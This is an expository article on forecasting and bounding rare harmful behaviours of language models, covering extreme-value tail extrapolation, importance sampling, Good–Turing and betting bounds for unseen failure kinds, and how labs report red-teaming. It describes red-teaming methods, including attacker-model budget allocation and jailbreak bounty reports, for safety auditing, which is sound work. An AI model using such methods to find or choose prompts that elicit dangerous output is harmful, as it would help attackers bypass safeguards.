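Some failed prompts may have come much closer to succeeding than others, but a clean record doesn't show which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict unwanted behaviour across many more prompts than they test. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both usually fail in an audit,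 but the first is far more dangerous after release.

The forecast takes four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the expected top score among n prompts: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

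The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many different distributions have a similar shape.

Suppose the line puts the most dangerous 1% of prompts at a probability of 10⁻⁶ or more, and the most dangerous 0.1% at 10⁻⁴ or more. On this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is two-thirds here. The forecast probability is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

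Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and judging many responses. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sizes, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the scores.

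They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget. To find the single most dangerous prompt, the team could have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive model write 10 to 100 times fewer. Forecasts based on a small sample from each model picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better most often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This is a best-arm problem with two arms, but each arm's value is its best result instead of its average, so an attacker model with a lower success rate can still be the right choice.

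The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts, and that the ten highest scores are enough to describe the tail. If both hold, it can extend a claim about tested attacks to many more requests of the same kind, but it can't predict what happens when someone invents a new attack.

### Later tests of the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

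They trace such errors to the method's assumptions. The tail may curve instead of following a straight line, or the later prompts may include a dangerous kind too rare to appear in the evaluation. In the second case, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and can be far too low. Better curve-fitting can't fix this, because the evaluation contains no information about the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its worst cases are easier to predict, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

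Angell and colleagues criticise the earlier work for relying on hand-crafted stand-ins for harm, such as specific sentences. They instead draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can use it but an outside auditor who can only query the model can't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for estimating rare behaviours without that access.

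### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals observed. If an auditor has 1,000 responses and has seen seven kinds of failure exactly once, the estimated chance that the next response shows a new kind is 0.7%.

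In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid whenever testing stops. To rule out a value u for the chance of a new kind of failure, the method tracks an imaginary bet. The bet is multiplied by 1 + λu after each output without a new kind of failure and by 1 − λ(1 − u) after each output with one, where λ is the size of the stake. If the true chance is u or more, the bet can't grow on average, so a large gain is evidence that the chance is lower. The method keeps starting new bets because the chance falls as testing uncovers more kinds of failure. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checks.

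In a clean audit, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, because the auditor hasn't seen any kind of failure even once. Any failure would be new, so an upper bound on the probability of a new failure bounds the same quantity as the rule of three. *STADS* (2018), a framework for software testing, treats the different paths through a program as species, so a test campaign without any crashes can still show how often new behaviour appears. An auditor could count kinds of response in the same way. If new kinds keep appearing, the audit has probably not covered the target's behaviour well.

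The estimate depends on how finely the auditor divides the kinds. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies these estimators to text outside red teaming, a fine grouping made nearly every item its own species, while a coarse grouping of the same data gave an estimated total of about 191 species for one task. The bound of Li and colleagues also covers only the uses that the test inputs represent. The auditor doesn't need to know the distribution of uses after release, but must draw test inputs from it or correct for a known difference between it and the distribution tested. Attackers may choose prompts that such a sample almost never contains.

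### What laboratories disclose

Published reports rarely contain enough information to calculate even the simplest of these bounds. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the share that were harmful.

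Some developers report hours of effort instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of a public red-teaming programme, estimates total hours from periods of user activity, calibrated against a survey of participants, who it acknowledges may have overstated their time. The programme also received 113 reports of jailbreaks. Hours help readers judge how hard people tried, but they don't translate into a number of independent trials, so they can't give an upper bound on a success rate.

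A count of attacks can exaggerate coverage if many are near-copies. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring how many building blocks each pair of attacks shares, excluding those common to the whole library. If every attack has equal weight, their effective number of attacks is K²/Σρ, where K is the number of attacks and Σρ is the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each attack with itself. Fifty attacks with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair count as about two. An auditor who reports fifty attacks with no successes should also report this effective number.
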